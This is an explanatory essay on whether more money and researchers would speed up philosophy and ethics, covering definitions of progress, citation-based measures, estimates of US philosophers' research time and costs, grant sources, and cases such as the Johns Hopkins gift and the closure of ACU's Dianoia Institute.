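# Whether more money and researchers would speed up philosophy and ethics

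## What would it mean for philosophy to go faster?

Philosophy is the study of very general questions that experiment and calculation do not answer on their own, such as how the mind relates to the body, what people can know, and whether anyone acts freely. Ethics is the branch of philosophy about right and wrong, what makes a life go well, and what people owe to one another and to other creatures. Most of this work now happens in universities, where philosophers divide their time between research and teaching. Philosophical research needs little equipment, so funding for it mostly pays for people's time.

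Some decisions about artificial intelligence may depend on unsettled ethical questions, such as how to treat a machine that might be conscious, so it has become urgent to know whether more money and more people would bring results sooner. Comșa (2026), in *AI and Consciousness*, calls the question of whether AI systems can be conscious intractable for now, partly because the mind-body problem is still open. *Artificial Minds, Human Disagreement* (2026) raises the prospect that disagreement about AI consciousness will grow into moral and political disagreement over how people should deal with such systems.

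### Three outputs

"Progress" in philosophy can mean three different things. Philosophers produce new arguments, distinctions and theories. Other philosophers come to accept some of these. And people outside philosophy, in courts, hospitals, ministries or engineering teams, use some of them.

Suppose a philosopher publishes a new account of what makes a patient's consent valid. The account is a new idea on the day it appears. It becomes accepted if most specialists adopt it after some years of objections and revisions. It comes into use if hospitals rewrite their consent procedures because of it.

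Any of these can happen without the next. Many philosophers once held that knowledge is justified true belief. In 1963 Edmund Gettier published counterexamples. Someone who reads the time off a stopped clock when it happens to be right has a justified true belief, but most people judge that he does not know the time. Philosophers widely accepted Gettier's point, but it mattered chiefly to other philosophers. A hospital can also adopt a rule about consent while philosophers still disagree about the theory behind it.

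### From money to use

Extra money affects the world outside philosophy only if it buys research time, researchers use that time to produce ideas, colleagues accept some of the ideas, and other people use some of those. Some of the benefit can be lost at each step. A university may take a grant and cut its own spending by the same amount. Two researchers may have the same idea. Readers may ignore a new theory because there are already many on the same subject, and a government ministry may never hear of an idea that would have helped it.

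Economists describe the strength of such a step by its elasticity, the percentage change in one quantity for each one per cent change in another. If a field takes on 10 per cent more researchers and then produces 5 per cent more new ideas, the elasticity of ideas with respect to researchers is 0.5. An elasticity of 1 means that ideas keep pace with researchers, and an elasticity of 0 means that the extra researchers add nothing. (In the economics of research this particular elasticity goes by the letter λ, lambda, while φ, phi, stands for the effect of existing knowledge on the finding of new ideas.)

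For a change as large as a doubling, a constant elasticity *e* multiplies the output by 2 to the power *e*. Along a chain the elasticities multiply. Here is what becomes of a doubling of money if each of the four links has an elasticity of 0.7, a figure invented for the illustration:

| Stage | Multiple of the old level | Increase |
|---|---|---|
| Money | 2 | 100 per cent |
| Research time | 2^0.7 ≈ 1.62 | 62 per cent |
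| New ideas | 2^0.49 ≈ 1.40 | 40 per cent |
| Accepted ideas | 2^0.34 ≈ 1.27 | 27 per cent |
| Ideas in use | 2^0.24 ≈ 1.18 | 18 per cent |

Less than a fifth of the increase reaches the end in this example, even though no single link is especially weak. One very weak link would reduce the effect further. If three of the links had an elasticity of 1 and acceptance had an elasticity of 0.1, doubling the money would increase ideas in use by only about 7 per cent, and no improvement in how funders choose grants would help much. An elasticity can also exceed 1, for instance if a neglected topic needs a certain number of people before any of them can make much progress.

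These figures are rates, and "faster" means a higher rate. If a field used to bring ten ideas into use in a decade, a rate 18 per cent higher would bring the tenth into use after about eight and a half years. Even that estimate is too generous, because it leaves out two delays. The acceptance lag is the time between an idea's publication and its wide discussion or acceptance among philosophers. The uptake lag is the time between its publication and its use in law, policy, institutions or technology. Money spent this year may therefore not affect the last row of the table until long afterwards.

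### What counts as progress

How well the chain seems to work depends on what one hopes it will produce, and philosophers disagree about that too.

David Chalmers (2015), in *Why Isn't There More Progress in Philosophy?*, concentrates on agreement. He grants that philosophy makes progress, but his central claim is that philosophers have not achieved "large collective convergence to the truth" on the big questions, such as how mind and body are related or what the basic principles of morality are. Convergence here is the increase in agreement, over a period, on the questions that philosophers thought big at its start. It counts as large only if it matches the convergence in mathematics and the natural sciences over the same period.

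Chalmers's main evidence is the 2009 PhilPapers Survey. About 2,000 philosophers at 99 leading departments received thirty questions, and about 47 per cent replied. On 23 of the thirty, the most popular view had less than 60 per cent support. Asked what makes actions right, 26 per cent favoured deontology (duties and rules), 24 per cent consequentialism (outcomes) and 18 per cent virtue ethics (good character). A single survey cannot show whether agreement has grown, and Chalmers says he would need the same survey from 1909, 1809 and so on. Without those, he compares progress on two lists of problems, one in mathematics and one in philosophy. This is rough evidence, because each list was drawn up by one man, but it shows a wide gap between the fields. Of the 23 problems that David Hilbert set mathematicians in 1900, Chalmers counted around ten as clearly solved and seven as partly solved.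 Of the problems in Bertrand Russell's *The Problems of Philosophy*, from 1912, he found none on which everyone had come to agree.

Chalmers's explanation bears directly on the case for hiring more philosophers. Mathematicians can start from axioms that everybody accepts, but an argument for a strong philosophical conclusion nearly always needs a premise that opponents can reject without giving up much. They reject it and adjust their view a little, and the usual result is a more sophisticated disagreement. If he is right, doubling the number of arguments would produce many more refined positions but perhaps hardly any more agreement, because opponents could still reject the premises.

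Daniel Stoljar's *Is there Progress in Philosophy?* defends what he calls reasonable optimism, the view that philosophers have solved reasonably many of their big problems and can expect to solve reasonably many more. He thinks the pessimists have miscounted. In a post for Oxford University Press, *Philosophy* (2018), he separates the topics of philosophy, which last, from the questions people ask about them, which change. For example, the relation of mind to body is a topic, and Descartes asked a particular question about it. He argued that thought could not be material, on the assumption that matter is nothing but extension in space. Scientists and philosophers later gave up that assumption, taking matter to be something that fills space, so his argument no longer worked. On this view, the mind-body problem that philosophers discuss today is a newer question.

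Stoljar treats David Hume's problem of induction in the same way. Hume argued that nobody can rationally infer that all emeralds are green from the emeralds seen so far. That follows if the premises of a rational inference must logically guarantee its conclusion, but few philosophers now believe that they must. In both cases philosophers solved the problem by dropping a supposed limit on what can be true or reasonably believed.

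Stoljar responds to the objection that this is only negative progress, the discovery that something is false. He argues that problems of this kind consist of claims that cannot all be true, so any solution has to give one of them up. Slezak (2018), in *Is There Progress in Philosophy?*, disputes the history instead, arguing that some controversies about the mind are essentially the same as they were in the seventeenth century.

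The two sides disagree less than their slogans suggest. Chalmers accepts that philosophers now have better arguments and methods, know of more possible views, agree on many smaller points (including Gettier's) and have sometimes applied their work to the world. He denies that this has produced collective answers to the big questions. In *Thinking about Progress*, Dellsén, Lawler and Norton trace much of the dispute to unstated definitions of progress. A field might progress by accepting theories that are closer to the truth, by reducing its stock of unsolved problems, by knowing more, or by understanding more. The same change can count as progress by one standard and not by another. If everyone in a field holds a poor theory and a minority then moves to a better one, the field's theories are closer to the truth on average, but its members agree less than before. Dellsén and colleagues add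 that a notion of progress should guide where money goes. A funder who wants agreement could reasonably judge a grant a failure, while one who wants more possible views to consider could reasonably judge the same grant a success.

Agreement among philosophers may also be a poor measure of progress. Smith (2024), in *Philosophical Agreement and Philosophical Progress*, starts from a theorem that Condorcet published in 1785. If people judge a yes-or-no question independently, and each is more likely than not to be right, then the larger the group, the more likely the majority is to be right. In a group of 101, the majority is right about 84 per cent of the time if each person is right 55 per cent of the time, but only about 16 per cent of the time if each is right 45 per cent of the time. In the second case, adding people makes the majority even less reliable. Smith argues that for many philosophical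 questions there is no good reason to think philosophers are more likely than not to be right, because people tend to gather and weigh evidence in favour of what they already believe, and intelligence does not protect them from this. She concludes that agreement is a poor test of philosophy's worth, not that philosophy is worthless. If she is right, greater agreement in a larger profession would not show that philosophers knew more.

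### Measuring it

Estimating the elasticity of philosophical progress with respect to money and researchers requires counting some kind of output, but the outputs that are easy to count are not quite the ones that matter.

Papers are the easiest output to count, and by that count philosophy has already sped up a great deal. But the count measures activity, and it rises just as much when authors split one idea into three articles as when they have three ideas. *Are Philosophers Absurd?* (2026) contrasts the long-term growth in professional philosophers' output with the lack of convergence on the big questions, and notes that many papers on narrow questions have very few readers.

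Citations come closer to measuring acceptance, since they show at least that somebody noticed the work. But an author may cite a paper to attack it, and philosophers cite sparingly. Daily Nous' *Citation Rates by Academic Field* (2022) describes a candidate for promotion to full professor with an h-index of 8 (eight works with at least eight citations each), which was a good score for a philosopher at that stage but one that a scientist in a high-citation field might have on leaving graduate school. With numbers so small, a few citations from a neighbouring discipline can outnumber those from philosophers. One remedy is to look only at leading philosophy journals, as Healy's *Citation Networks in Philosophy* (2013) did with some 2,200 articles from four of them. Healy says that the citations show what people in those high-prestige journals were talking about, and that he is not judging the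 quality of the discussion.

Another remedy is the SEP citation count, the number of entries in the *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy*, a widely used online reference work, that cite a given author. Eric Schwitzgebel's *The 378 Most-Cited Contemporary Authors in the SEP* counts each author born since 1900 once per main entry that cites them. David Lewis comes first with 307 entries, followed by W. V. O. Quine with 213, Hilary Putnam with 190, John Rawls with 168 and Saul Kripke with 159. The same five, in another order, led a poll on the best English-language philosophers since 1957, which suggests that the count captures standing within that community.

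Schwitzgebel acknowledges that his count ranks philosophers who did their best work before 1960 too low, because the encyclopedia's entries favour recent work. It also underrates anyone who transformed a single area, because the ranking depends on how many entries mention a philosopher. Michel Foucault has enormous influence in universities around the world, but he ties for 187th place because mainstream English-speaking philosophers seldom cite him.

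SEP citation counts can help show who gained influence when the profession grew, but not how much more it found out. Schwitzgebel's *Further Reflections on the Most-Cited Works in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy* (2025) gives the number of main entries as 1,778, so roughly one in six cites Lewis. That share reflects how philosophers divide their attention. If they had twice as many good ideas next year, the encyclopedia would not double in length, and the scores might hardly change.

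Surveys such as PhilPapers measure acceptance more directly, but only for the questions their designers chose and the years in which they ran. None of these instruments measures how ideas are used outside philosophy. That requires tracing a particular idea into a particular statute, hospital rule or piece of software, and then asking whether it would have got there anyway.

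## How many philosophers are there, and who pays for their research?

*Philosophy Departments Today* (Bradburn, Townsend and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of department heads for the American Academy of Arts and Sciences. It estimates that in the fall of 2023 the United States had 744 departments awarding degrees in philosophy, and that 8,620 people taught in them full-time or part-time. About 63 per cent of them had tenure (a permanent post) or were on the tenure track, meaning that their university would decide within a few years whether to keep them permanently. The 120 departments with doctoral programmes admitted 570 new students that fall.

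Only 49 per cent of the departments replied, so these numbers are approximate. The survey covered only four-year institutions that had awarded at least five philosophy degrees over five years, and it probably missed many ethicists who work in medical, law and business schools.

Philosophy is a middle-sized field by the standards of the humanities. An earlier round of the survey, which Daily Nous' *Facts and Figures About U.S. Philosophy Departments* summarises, put the number of philosophy teachers in 2017 at 6,735, compared with 24,060 in English, 15,640 in history and 5,090 in anthropology. (The 2017 round covered a narrower set of departments, so the higher figure for 2023 does not mean that philosophy grew.)

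The profession may be shrinking. Departments hired 410 permanent teachers for the 2023–24 academic year, but over the previous two years they had lost an average of 620 teachers a year, more than half of them to retirement. A gap of 210 a year would be about 2.4 per cent of the total. The true gap may be smaller, because the figure for hires includes only permanent posts, while the figure for losses seems to include everyone. Still, 39 per cent of department heads thought their tenured and tenure-track staff had shrunk since 2020, and only 17 per cent thought it had grown.

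Figures for the rest of the world are much rougher. The Philosophy Documentation Center's *International Directory of Philosophy* has contact details for over 29,000 philosophers in more than 130 countries. Price (2011), in *The number of academics and graduate students in the world*, assumed that the United States has a quarter of the world's academics. If the same is true of philosophers, the US figure of 8,620 gives a rough estimate of 34,000 worldwide. Far fewer people take part in the English-language debates that most of the measures in the previous section cover. For a 2020 survey of philosophers' opinions, PhilPapers' *Target Population* included 6,112 regular faculty members in six English-speaking countries and 1,573 philosophers elsewhere who publish in English. It excluded the smallest departments.

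### Research paid for by teaching

Universities employ philosophers mainly to teach, but also expect them to spend part of their week on research. Tuition fees, state budgets and endowments fund their salaries, and so most philosophical research, although nobody records this money as research funding.

Teaching matters a great deal even in tenure decisions. In the American Academy of Arts & Sciences' *Tenure, Undergraduate Assessment, and Community Engagement in Humanities Departments, 2012–13*, 78 per cent of humanities departments called teaching essential for tenure, and 54 per cent called publications essential.

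This arrangement ties the amount of research to the demand for teaching and to the kind of contract that universities offer. According to Daily Nous' *A Trove of Data about Philosophy Departments in the US*, the number of bachelor's degrees in philosophy awarded by American departments fell by about a sixth, from 9,850 in 2012 to 8,170 in 2023. Over the same period the share of philosophy teachers with tenure or on the tenure track fell from about 69 to 63 per cent. Teachers outside the tenure system have less time for research. In the fall of 2023 those with full-time posts taught an average of 101 undergraduates each, compared with 55 for tenured and tenure-track teachers. While 93 per cent of departments offered research support to full-time tenured and tenure-track staff, only 72 per cent offered it to other full-time staff and 33 per cent to part-timers.

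### How much research time is there?

A simple estimate is the number of tenured and tenure-track philosophers multiplied by the share of their time they spend on research. The result is in full-time equivalents, where one unit is the research time of someone who only does research.

Sixty-three per cent of 8,620 is about 5,430 people. *The national survey of academic researchers* (Myers, Tham and colleagues, 2026) asked professors at 158 American universities how they expected to divide their working hours over the next five years. On average, they expected to spend 36 per cent on research, 26 per cent on teaching and 8 per cent on raising funds. If philosophers spend the same share on research, 5,430 of them are equivalent to about 1,950 full-time researchers.

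That is probably too many, because Myers and colleagues chose the 158 universities with the largest research budgets, and about a third of tenured and tenure-track philosophers work at smaller or more teaching-centred institutions. The National Center for Education Statistics' *Percentage distribution of full-time instructional faculty and staff in degree-granting institutions* (2006) gives the last federal figures on how academics at different kinds of institution spend their time, from the fall of 2003. There are no later figures because the government suspended the survey indefinitely, as the American Academy of Arts & Sciences noted in *Full-Time Faculty as a Percentage of All Postsecondary Faculty*. Research took up 33 to 34 per cent of working time at research universities, close to the newer figure, but 11 to 15 per cent at comprehensive institutions, which mostly teach up to master's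 level, and 13 per cent at private liberal arts colleges.

The table below uses the newer figure for research universities and the federal figures for the rest. The numbers of philosophers come from Bradburn and colleagues. Their counts by type of institution add up to 5,710, slightly more than 63 per cent of the total.

| Type of institution | Tenured and tenure-track philosophers | Share of time on research | Full-time equivalents |
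|---|---|---|---|
| Primarily research | 3,690 | 36 per cent | 1,330 |
| Master's | 1,200 | 14 per cent | 170 |
| Primarily undergraduate | 820 | 13 per cent | 100 |
| Total | 5,710 | 28 per cent | 1,600 |

So about 1,600 is a better estimate for the United States than 1,950, but it could easily be wrong by several hundred. Both time surveys cover all academic fields, and philosophers may differ from the average. Only about 3 per cent of the professors whom Myers and colleagues invited completed the survey, although those who did had publication and grant records much like everyone else's. The first row may be too high, because it includes many universities that do less research than the 158. In 2003 academics at such universities spent only 22 to 25 per cent of their time on research. But the estimate may also be too low, because the table leaves out roughly 2,900 teachers outside the tenure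 system and 4,910 graduate students, some of whom publish.

European figures are similar. *The political economy of academic publishing* cites a 2017 estimate by an Austrian union of university professors that put the research share at 25 per cent. Professors in the paper's own sample put it at 35 per cent, using a generous definition of research. If philosophers elsewhere have about as much research time as American ones, the world total is roughly 5,000 to 6,500 full-time equivalents.

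American universities spend a good deal on philosophy research without labelling it as such. Humanities professors in the survey by Myers and colleagues earned about $130,000 a year. At that salary, 1,600 full-time researchers would cost a little over $200 million a year. Smaller colleges pay less, but this estimate also leaves out pensions, health insurance and offices.

### Direct grants

Project grants to philosophers are tiny by comparison. The main federal agency for subjects like philosophy, the National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH), has awarded over $6 billion since 1965, or roughly $100 million a year, but that money also supports museums and every other humanities discipline.

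Philosophers receive a small and variable share of funding from the National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH). Daily Nous' *Philosophers Among Recent NEH Grant Winners* describes a round in which they received $400,000 of $33.8 million, about 1 per cent. Six of the seven recipients got $60,000 each, the endowment's rate for a full year of work, so the grants to philosophers paid for less than seven years of one person's time in total. Four of the seven projects were studies or translations of historical philosophers (Suárez, Avicenna, Kant and Locke).

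Philosophers did better in another round of NEH grants, receiving about $1.5 million of the $30 million awarded, or 5 per cent. But according to the project list in Daily Nous' *Philosophers Among Recent NEH Grant Winners (updated)*, nearly three fifths of that money paid for seminars and courses, including two for schoolteachers. Most of the rest paid for editions and translations of older texts. These projects are worth funding, but they add little to the time philosophers spend on unsolved problems.

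A change in the kinds of post that universities offer can easily outweigh such grants. If 69 per cent of today's 8,620 teachers had tenure or were on the tenure track, as in 2012, about 520 more of them would hold such posts. At the average research share in the table, those 520 would supply around 145 full-time equivalents of research every year. Some of that time is not lost, since people in less secure posts also do research, but even a third of it would be several times what the seven grants funded.

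Money from the National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH) has also become less dependable. In April 2025 the agency cancelled more than a thousand grants it had already awarded. By September 2026 its website had a notice for grant holders about the reinstatement of awards. The agency has kept making new awards, including a round that reflected the Trump administration's interest in subjects such as the country's founding (Veltman 2026, *NEH announces $41M in new grants*). In November 2026 it still offered fellowships that pay individual scholars for research time (National Endowment for the Humanities, *Fellowships*).

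Most federal money for philosophers comes from health and science agencies rather than the National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH). Of the 2,876 philosophy faculty members in the database behind Academic Analytics' *Academic Discipline FastFacts* (2020), 7.6 per cent, or about 220 people, held federal funding. The National Institutes of Health supplied 37 per cent of the money, for work on genetics and on the ethics of research on large populations. The National Science Foundation supplied 35 per cent, for work on collaboration between disciplines and on the ethical conduct of science. The NEH supplied 14 per cent. Philosophers can get much more public money if their questions matter to scientists or doctors. They also receive private money, above all from the John Templeton Foundation, and AI companies now employ some philosophers directly.

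Public funding in Britain depends less on student numbers. Besides paying for teaching, the state gives each university a yearly sum for research, based on how expert panels have rated its past work, and the university decides how to spend it. The Arts and Humanities Research Council also funds particular projects and doctoral students, and philosophers compete for this money with historians, linguists and others.

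The European Research Council makes much larger awards than the NEH. Its grants for early-career researchers are worth up to €1.5 million over five years, enough for a philosopher to employ a small team. One such grant can exceed the total philosophers won in the better of the two NEH rounds. But few philosophers win one, and most European philosophers, like American ones, do their research in time that a university pays for.

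### How many people work on one question?

American philosophers do the equivalent of 1,600 full-time researchers' work, spread over a great many subjects. If they divided all their research time equally among the 100 questions in the 2020 survey of philosophers' opinions, each question would get the equivalent of 16 full-time researchers. The real average must be lower, because the list was far from complete and many philosophers study historical texts instead.

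The department survey did not record specialisms, so the share of philosophers who work in ethics has to be guessed. A third is reasonable if ethics includes political philosophy and applied fields such as medical ethics. That gives about 530 full-time equivalents in the United States and perhaps 2,000 worldwide.

Population ethics, one small part of this, is the study of how to compare futures in which different numbers of people exist, for example whether a larger population with worse lives could be better than a smaller one with good lives. If it took up 2 per cent of research time in ethics, an invented figure, the equivalent of about eleven full-time researchers would work on it in the United States and about forty worldwide. Since American philosophers spend on average 28 per cent of their time on research, the eleven in the United States would be about forty professors who each spent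 all their research hours on population ethics.

Because so few researchers work on a question like this, doubling the work on it would cost far less than doubling all of philosophy. Eleven more full-time researchers at $130,000 each would cost about $1.4 million a year in salaries, while doubling the research time of all American philosophers would cost over $200 million. A single European grant for a team of four would increase the world's research time on population ethics by about a tenth, if none of the four would have worked on it anyway.

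## Would new money buy more research, and on the questions funders choose?

Money buys research time quickly only where trained people are available to do the research. In a field short of them, a sudden rise in funding mostly pushes up salaries, because employers compete for the same few researchers and new ones take years to train. Philosophy has the opposite problem, because its doctoral programmes produce far more graduates than universities hire for permanent posts.

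Carolyn Dicey Jennings's *Placement, Program Ratings, Student Comments, and Keywords* covers 6,314 people who received doctorates between 2014 and 2024, mostly from English-language programmes. Forty per cent had found permanent academic jobs, 34 per cent were in temporary ones and 17 per cent worked outside universities. She had no employment record for the rest. In 2025, 34 per cent of those who had graduated within the previous five years held permanent posts, compared with 30 per cent of the equivalent group in her project's 2022 report. The improvement may not be real, since her records for the latest graduates are incomplete.

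Job advertisements have not kept up with the supply either. Charles Lassiter's *2023 Philosophy Primary Job Cycle Report* found no growth since 2014 in junior tenure-track posts during the main hiring season, July to December. The trend looks different without 2020, the first year of the pandemic.

A funder who advertised a hundred research posts could therefore probably fill them within a year. About 2,150 of the graduates in Jennings's data were in temporary academic jobs, and many of them would presumably welcome something better. But hiring a hundred of them would add less than a hundred full-time researchers' work, because most already do some research. A hire who had been teaching full-time would add almost one full-time researcher's work, while a hire who left another research fellowship would add nothing unless a new person took that fellowship.

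### What a doubling would cost

American philosophers together spend as much time on research as roughly 1,600 to 1,950 full-time researchers would. If the true figure is 1,900 and each additional full-time researcher costs $100,000 a year, doubling that research time would cost about $190 million a year.

A salary of $100,000 is probably too low. Johns Hopkins University advertised a junior philosophy post, *Miller Faculty Fellow and Assistant Professor*, at $101,000 to $138,000, and an employer also has to pay for health insurance, pensions and offices. Humanities professors at large research universities earn roughly $130,000. At that salary, 1,900 researchers would cost $247 million. At $100,000 each, the lower estimate of 1,600 researchers would cost $160 million.

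All these figures assume that the new people would only do research. Ordinary professors spend, on average, about 28 per cent of their time on research, so a funder would have to hire nearly 6,800 of them to gain 1,900 full-time equivalents. That is more than the country's current number of tenured and tenure-track philosophers. At $100,000 each, they would cost about $680 million a year, though this would also pay for a great deal of teaching.

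### Ways to spend it

One option is a teaching buyout, in which a grant pays the university to hire someone else to teach one of a philosopher's courses. If a professor spends 26 per cent of her time teaching four courses a year and 36 per cent on research, dropping one course frees about 6.5 per cent of her time. If she spends all of that on research, her research time rises by 18 per cent.

A philosopher whose teaching is bought out may not get to spend the freed time on research, because her head of department can fill it with committee work. Her replacement may also be a part-timer with hardly any research time. The supply of teaching to buy out is limited too. If funders released all 3,690 tenured and tenure-track philosophers at primarily research universities from every course they teach, they would gain about 960 full-time equivalents, half of what a doubling requires.

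Postdoctoral fellowships are research posts that last a few years, and they draw directly on the surplus of people with new doctorates. A fellow who doesn't teach adds almost one full-time researcher, though fellows spend part of their time applying for the next job. If the number of permanent posts stays the same, funding twice as many fellows mostly means that more people leave philosophy at thirty-five instead of thirty, but philosophy still gains the research they do in the meantime.

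An endowed chair, a professorship paid for by the income from a donation, lasts much longer, but it is also the clearest example of how a gift can fail to add any research. Suppose a university is about to spend $150,000 a year on replacing a retired ethicist when a donor endows a chair in ethics. The university can give the chair to the person it would have hired anyway and spend its own $150,000 on a new car park, in which case the gift hasn't increased the number of philosophers.

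Partial displacement is harder to notice. If a university cuts its own spending on philosophy by 60 cents for each dollar donated, each dollar adds only 40 cents to philosophy funding. Specifying the subject of a chair helps only if the university would not have hired in that subject anyway. Buyouts, fellowships and institutes carry the same risk, but it is especially serious for chairs because universities hire professors with or without donors.

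The last option is to fund a research institute. The philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell sees three advantages in institutes. Their staff work on a common mission, whereas members of a department can study whatever they like. Institutes also keep promising young researchers in the profession, and people who work near one another on related problems may achieve more than they would apart. But he suspects that funders in effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good, favour institutes too much. He argues that the best researcher elsewhere in academia who is willing to do the work is likely to be better than the next person an institute would hire, so extra money should more often go to individuals outside institutes.

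Chappell discloses that, as an individual academic, he has received such grants and would like more. He also raises the main objection, which is that a professor already has a salary and will do some of the research without a grant. Funders should therefore compare how much research each grant adds. A young philosopher who would otherwise have left the field adds everything she writes at the institute, while a professor with a buyout adds only what she writes in the extra hours. But if a university charges a quarter of a professor's teaching costs for a quarter of her teaching, each extra hour of her research costs about as much as an hour of anyone else's at the same salary. In that case, Chappell's argument works as long as good people still have teaching to give up.

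### Johns Hopkins and the Dianoia Institute

In January 2018 the investor William H. Miller III, a former philosophy graduate student at Johns Hopkins University, gave its philosophy department $75 million. According to Daily Nous' *Johns Hopkins Philosophy To Receive $75 Million Gift* (2018), the money was to add nine professors to the existing 13, provide $10 million for graduate students and postdoctoral fellows, and support junior staff and new undergraduate courses.

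The growth has been slow. Times Higher Education's *Johns Hopkins’ philosophy department receives $75 million gift* reported that the university planned to reach 22 professors within ten years. In September 2025, more than seven years after the gift, the department was still recruiting for the expansion. The university's job advertisement, *Associate or Full Professor (endowed chair)*, offered between $118,000 and $307,500 for a specialist in ethics or a related field. PhilPeople, an online directory of philosophers, lists 23 regular faculty members in the department, though some may belong mainly to other departments.

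Most of the gift probably paid for things the university would not have done otherwise. Richard Bett, the head of the department, wrote in *Statement from the Chair of the Department of Philosophy at Johns Hopkins* (Blog of the APA, 2018) that 13 professors was an all-time high. It seems unlikely that the department would have grown to 22 without help.

The effect on philosophy as a whole is less clear. The department has advertised for people "of outstanding international reputation", and most such people already have jobs. When one of them moves to Hopkins, philosophy gains a post only if the old employer fills the vacancy. If it does, a chain of moves may end with a job for somebody from the surplus of job candidates. If it doesn't, Hopkins gains a philosopher and the other university loses one. Since many American departments have been shrinking, some vacancies presumably go unfilled.

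Even in the best case, the gain in research time is small. Nine professors who spend 36 per cent of their time on research do the work of about three full-time researchers, or somewhat more if they teach less than average. If the university spends an assumed 4 per cent of a $75 million endowment each year, that provides around $3 million, enough to pay thirty full-time researchers $100,000 each. Miller also wanted more undergraduates to study philosophy, and his money should last indefinitely. But a funder who wanted to double American research time through endowments at that rate would need $4.75 billion, more than sixty times Miller's gift.

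Australian Catholic University took a faster route by recruiting academics from other universities. In April 2019 it announced a new philosophy institute, later called Dianoia, under Stephen Finlay, recruited from the University of Southern California. Finlay told Honi Soit, a student newspaper, that the university had promised recruits permanent posts with no teaching, and that many of them had given up tenure elsewhere. An academic who leaves an ordinary professorship for such a post can go from spending about a third of their working time on research to spending nearly all of it.

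The institute did well by its own account. In Leiter Reports' *Statement by Dianoia Institute of Philosophy on Proposed ACU Change Plan* (2023), its members wrote that the university's doctoral programme in philosophy had become the second highest ranked at any Catholic institution in the English-speaking world. In Australian Catholic University's *Academic Final Change Management Plan* (2023), managers announced that they would close the institute, even though they called its staff "a world-class collection of researchers".

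Their reasons were financial. The institute had the equivalent of 14 full-time academics, compared with 6.4 in the university's teaching school of philosophy, and income from students paid for most of the research in the university's institutes. Spending on those institutes had risen from 9.9 million Australian dollars in 2014 to 37.2 million in 2022, according to Australian Catholic University's *What changes are currently underway at ACU and why?*. The philosophers disputed this account, arguing that spending on academic staff had stayed flat since 2017 and that the deficits began in 2022, after a change of administration.

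The university offered the institute's philosophers five new posts that combined research with teaching, and nine people lost their jobs (Daily Nous, *ACU Finalizes Plan to Close Dianoia Institute of Philosophy*, 2023). Managers had assured Finlay that he would keep his post, but they dismissed him in 2024, and he moved to the University of Illinois the following year (Daily Nous, *Finlay to Illinois at Urbana-Champaign*, 2025). The Australian National University hired Gillian Russell, and a former colleague of Finlay's commented that most of the others had also found positions.

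Philosophy therefore kept these people but lost most of the extra research time after about four years. By both sides' accounts, the quality of the research did not protect it. Tuition fees paid for Dianoia's research, as they do for most philosophical research, but its researchers did not teach the students, so they were an obvious target once money was short. A future funder could avoid the problem with an endowment, at the kind of price seen at Hopkins, or with a contract that guarantees the money for a fixed number of years.

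### Does money change the subject?

A funder usually wants more work on a particular question, such as the moral status of animals, but most philosophers already have other interests. Kyle Myers (2020), in *The Elasticity of Science*, measured how scientists respond when the US National Institutes of Health offers grants for specific topics. He found that moving a scientist even slightly away from her usual subject takes a substantial amount of money. But targeted grants seemed to attract more productive scientists, which may more than offset the extra cost.

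Philosophers may be cheaper to redirect because they have no laboratory to refit, and someone who works on personal identity can start writing about uploaded minds within a month. But moving to a more distant subject would mean giving up the reputation and years of reading tied to their old one. Nobody seems to have repeated Myers's estimate for philosophy, so the evidence consists of individual cases.

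The John Templeton Foundation, the best known of these funders, supports work on what it calls the "Big Questions", including free will, consciousness and the afterlife. Many of these questions have a religious side. According to the journalist Nathan Schneider, quoted in Zhu's *The philosophy of Templeton*, the National Endowment for the Humanities typically gave individual philosophers $25,000 to $50,000 around 2012, while several of Templeton's grants ran to six or seven figures.

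In 2013 the philosopher Jason Stanley announced that he would take no money from the Templeton Foundation and would not speak at conferences it funded. He told Inside Higher Ed that he worried less about the foundation's worldview than about a single source giving large grants for a few topics. "People tend to respond to the agendas of their funders in unconscious ways," he said, and he feared most for young philosophers. Peter Godfrey-Smith agreed, arguing that the money affected philosophers' judgments of what deserves attention. But several philosophers in the debate thought the foundation clearly attached no ideological conditions to its grants. Tim Maudlin said that the grants had let people in the foundations of physics do work they already wanted to do.

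If Maudlin is right about those grants, they gave people time to work without much changing what they worked on. Other grants do seem to have changed people's subjects. Alfred Mele had shown little interest in the religious implications of free will before he won a Templeton grant, and the project it funded had a part devoted to theology. *The Templeton Effect*, a blog post about Schneider's reporting, gives the new field of philosophy of cosmology as an example of money influencing what academics pursue. Both cases fit fairly well with Myers's finding that large grants moved people to topics near their own.

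Universities can also change what a field studies by choosing whom to hire. In *AI in the philosophy job market*, Lassiter (2026) searched for advertisements mentioning AI or related terms on PhilJobs, the main English-language site for academic philosophy jobs. Their share rose from about 1 per cent in 2013 to 16 per cent in 2025. Lassiter estimates that errors in the keyword search make any one year's count uncertain by 10 to 15 per cent, which is far too little to explain the rise.

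Meyvis (2026), in *AI and the job market for philosophers*, points out that the recent part of that rise, from 2023 to 2025, came from a fall in the total number of jobs rather than an increase in AI jobs. To take invented numbers, if 40 out of 400 advertisements mention AI one year and 40 out of 250 do so two years later, the share rises from 10 to 16 per cent without any extra posts. Universities in this example have cut other posts and kept those in AI. That shifts the balance of research, but it gives no reason to think that interest in AI has brought new money into philosophy. Daily Nous' *The Demand for Philosophers* makes the same point about total demand.

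Philosophers disagree about whether universities can fill these jobs well. In *The demand for philosophy of AI in job ads is as huge* (2026), a post on his blog Leiter Reports, Brian Leiter predicted "a lot of weak appointments" because few philosophers have real expertise in AI. Meyvis replied that nobody has long experience with generative AI, so philosophers are not at a special disadvantage. Philosophers in general are easy to hire because there is a surplus of them, but that surplus shrinks when a funder wants a specialist in something new.

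Applicants can also meet a funder's wishes without changing their research much. When Daily Nous published Lassiter's analysis, one reader advised job-seekers to publish just enough on AI to qualify, then return to their own interests. Another expected the boom to last because the people hired now will teach graduate students, who will then look for jobs in the same field. A funder who pays for a post with no conditions on later research could get either result.

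### Philosophers at AI companies

AI companies now compete for some of the same people. Daily Nous' *Philosophers Working in or with AI Firms & Organizations* (2026) lists Amanda Askell, Joe Carlsmith, Ben Levinstein and Jackson Kernion at Anthropic, and Iason Gabriel, Adam Bales, Atoosa Kasirzadeh, Arianna Manzini and Julia Haas at Google DeepMind. In July 2026 the site added Harvey Lederman, who was joining Anthropic to work on alignment and character while continuing to teach at New York University. Readers named others, including Geoff Keeling at Google and Lisa Miracchi Titus at Meta.

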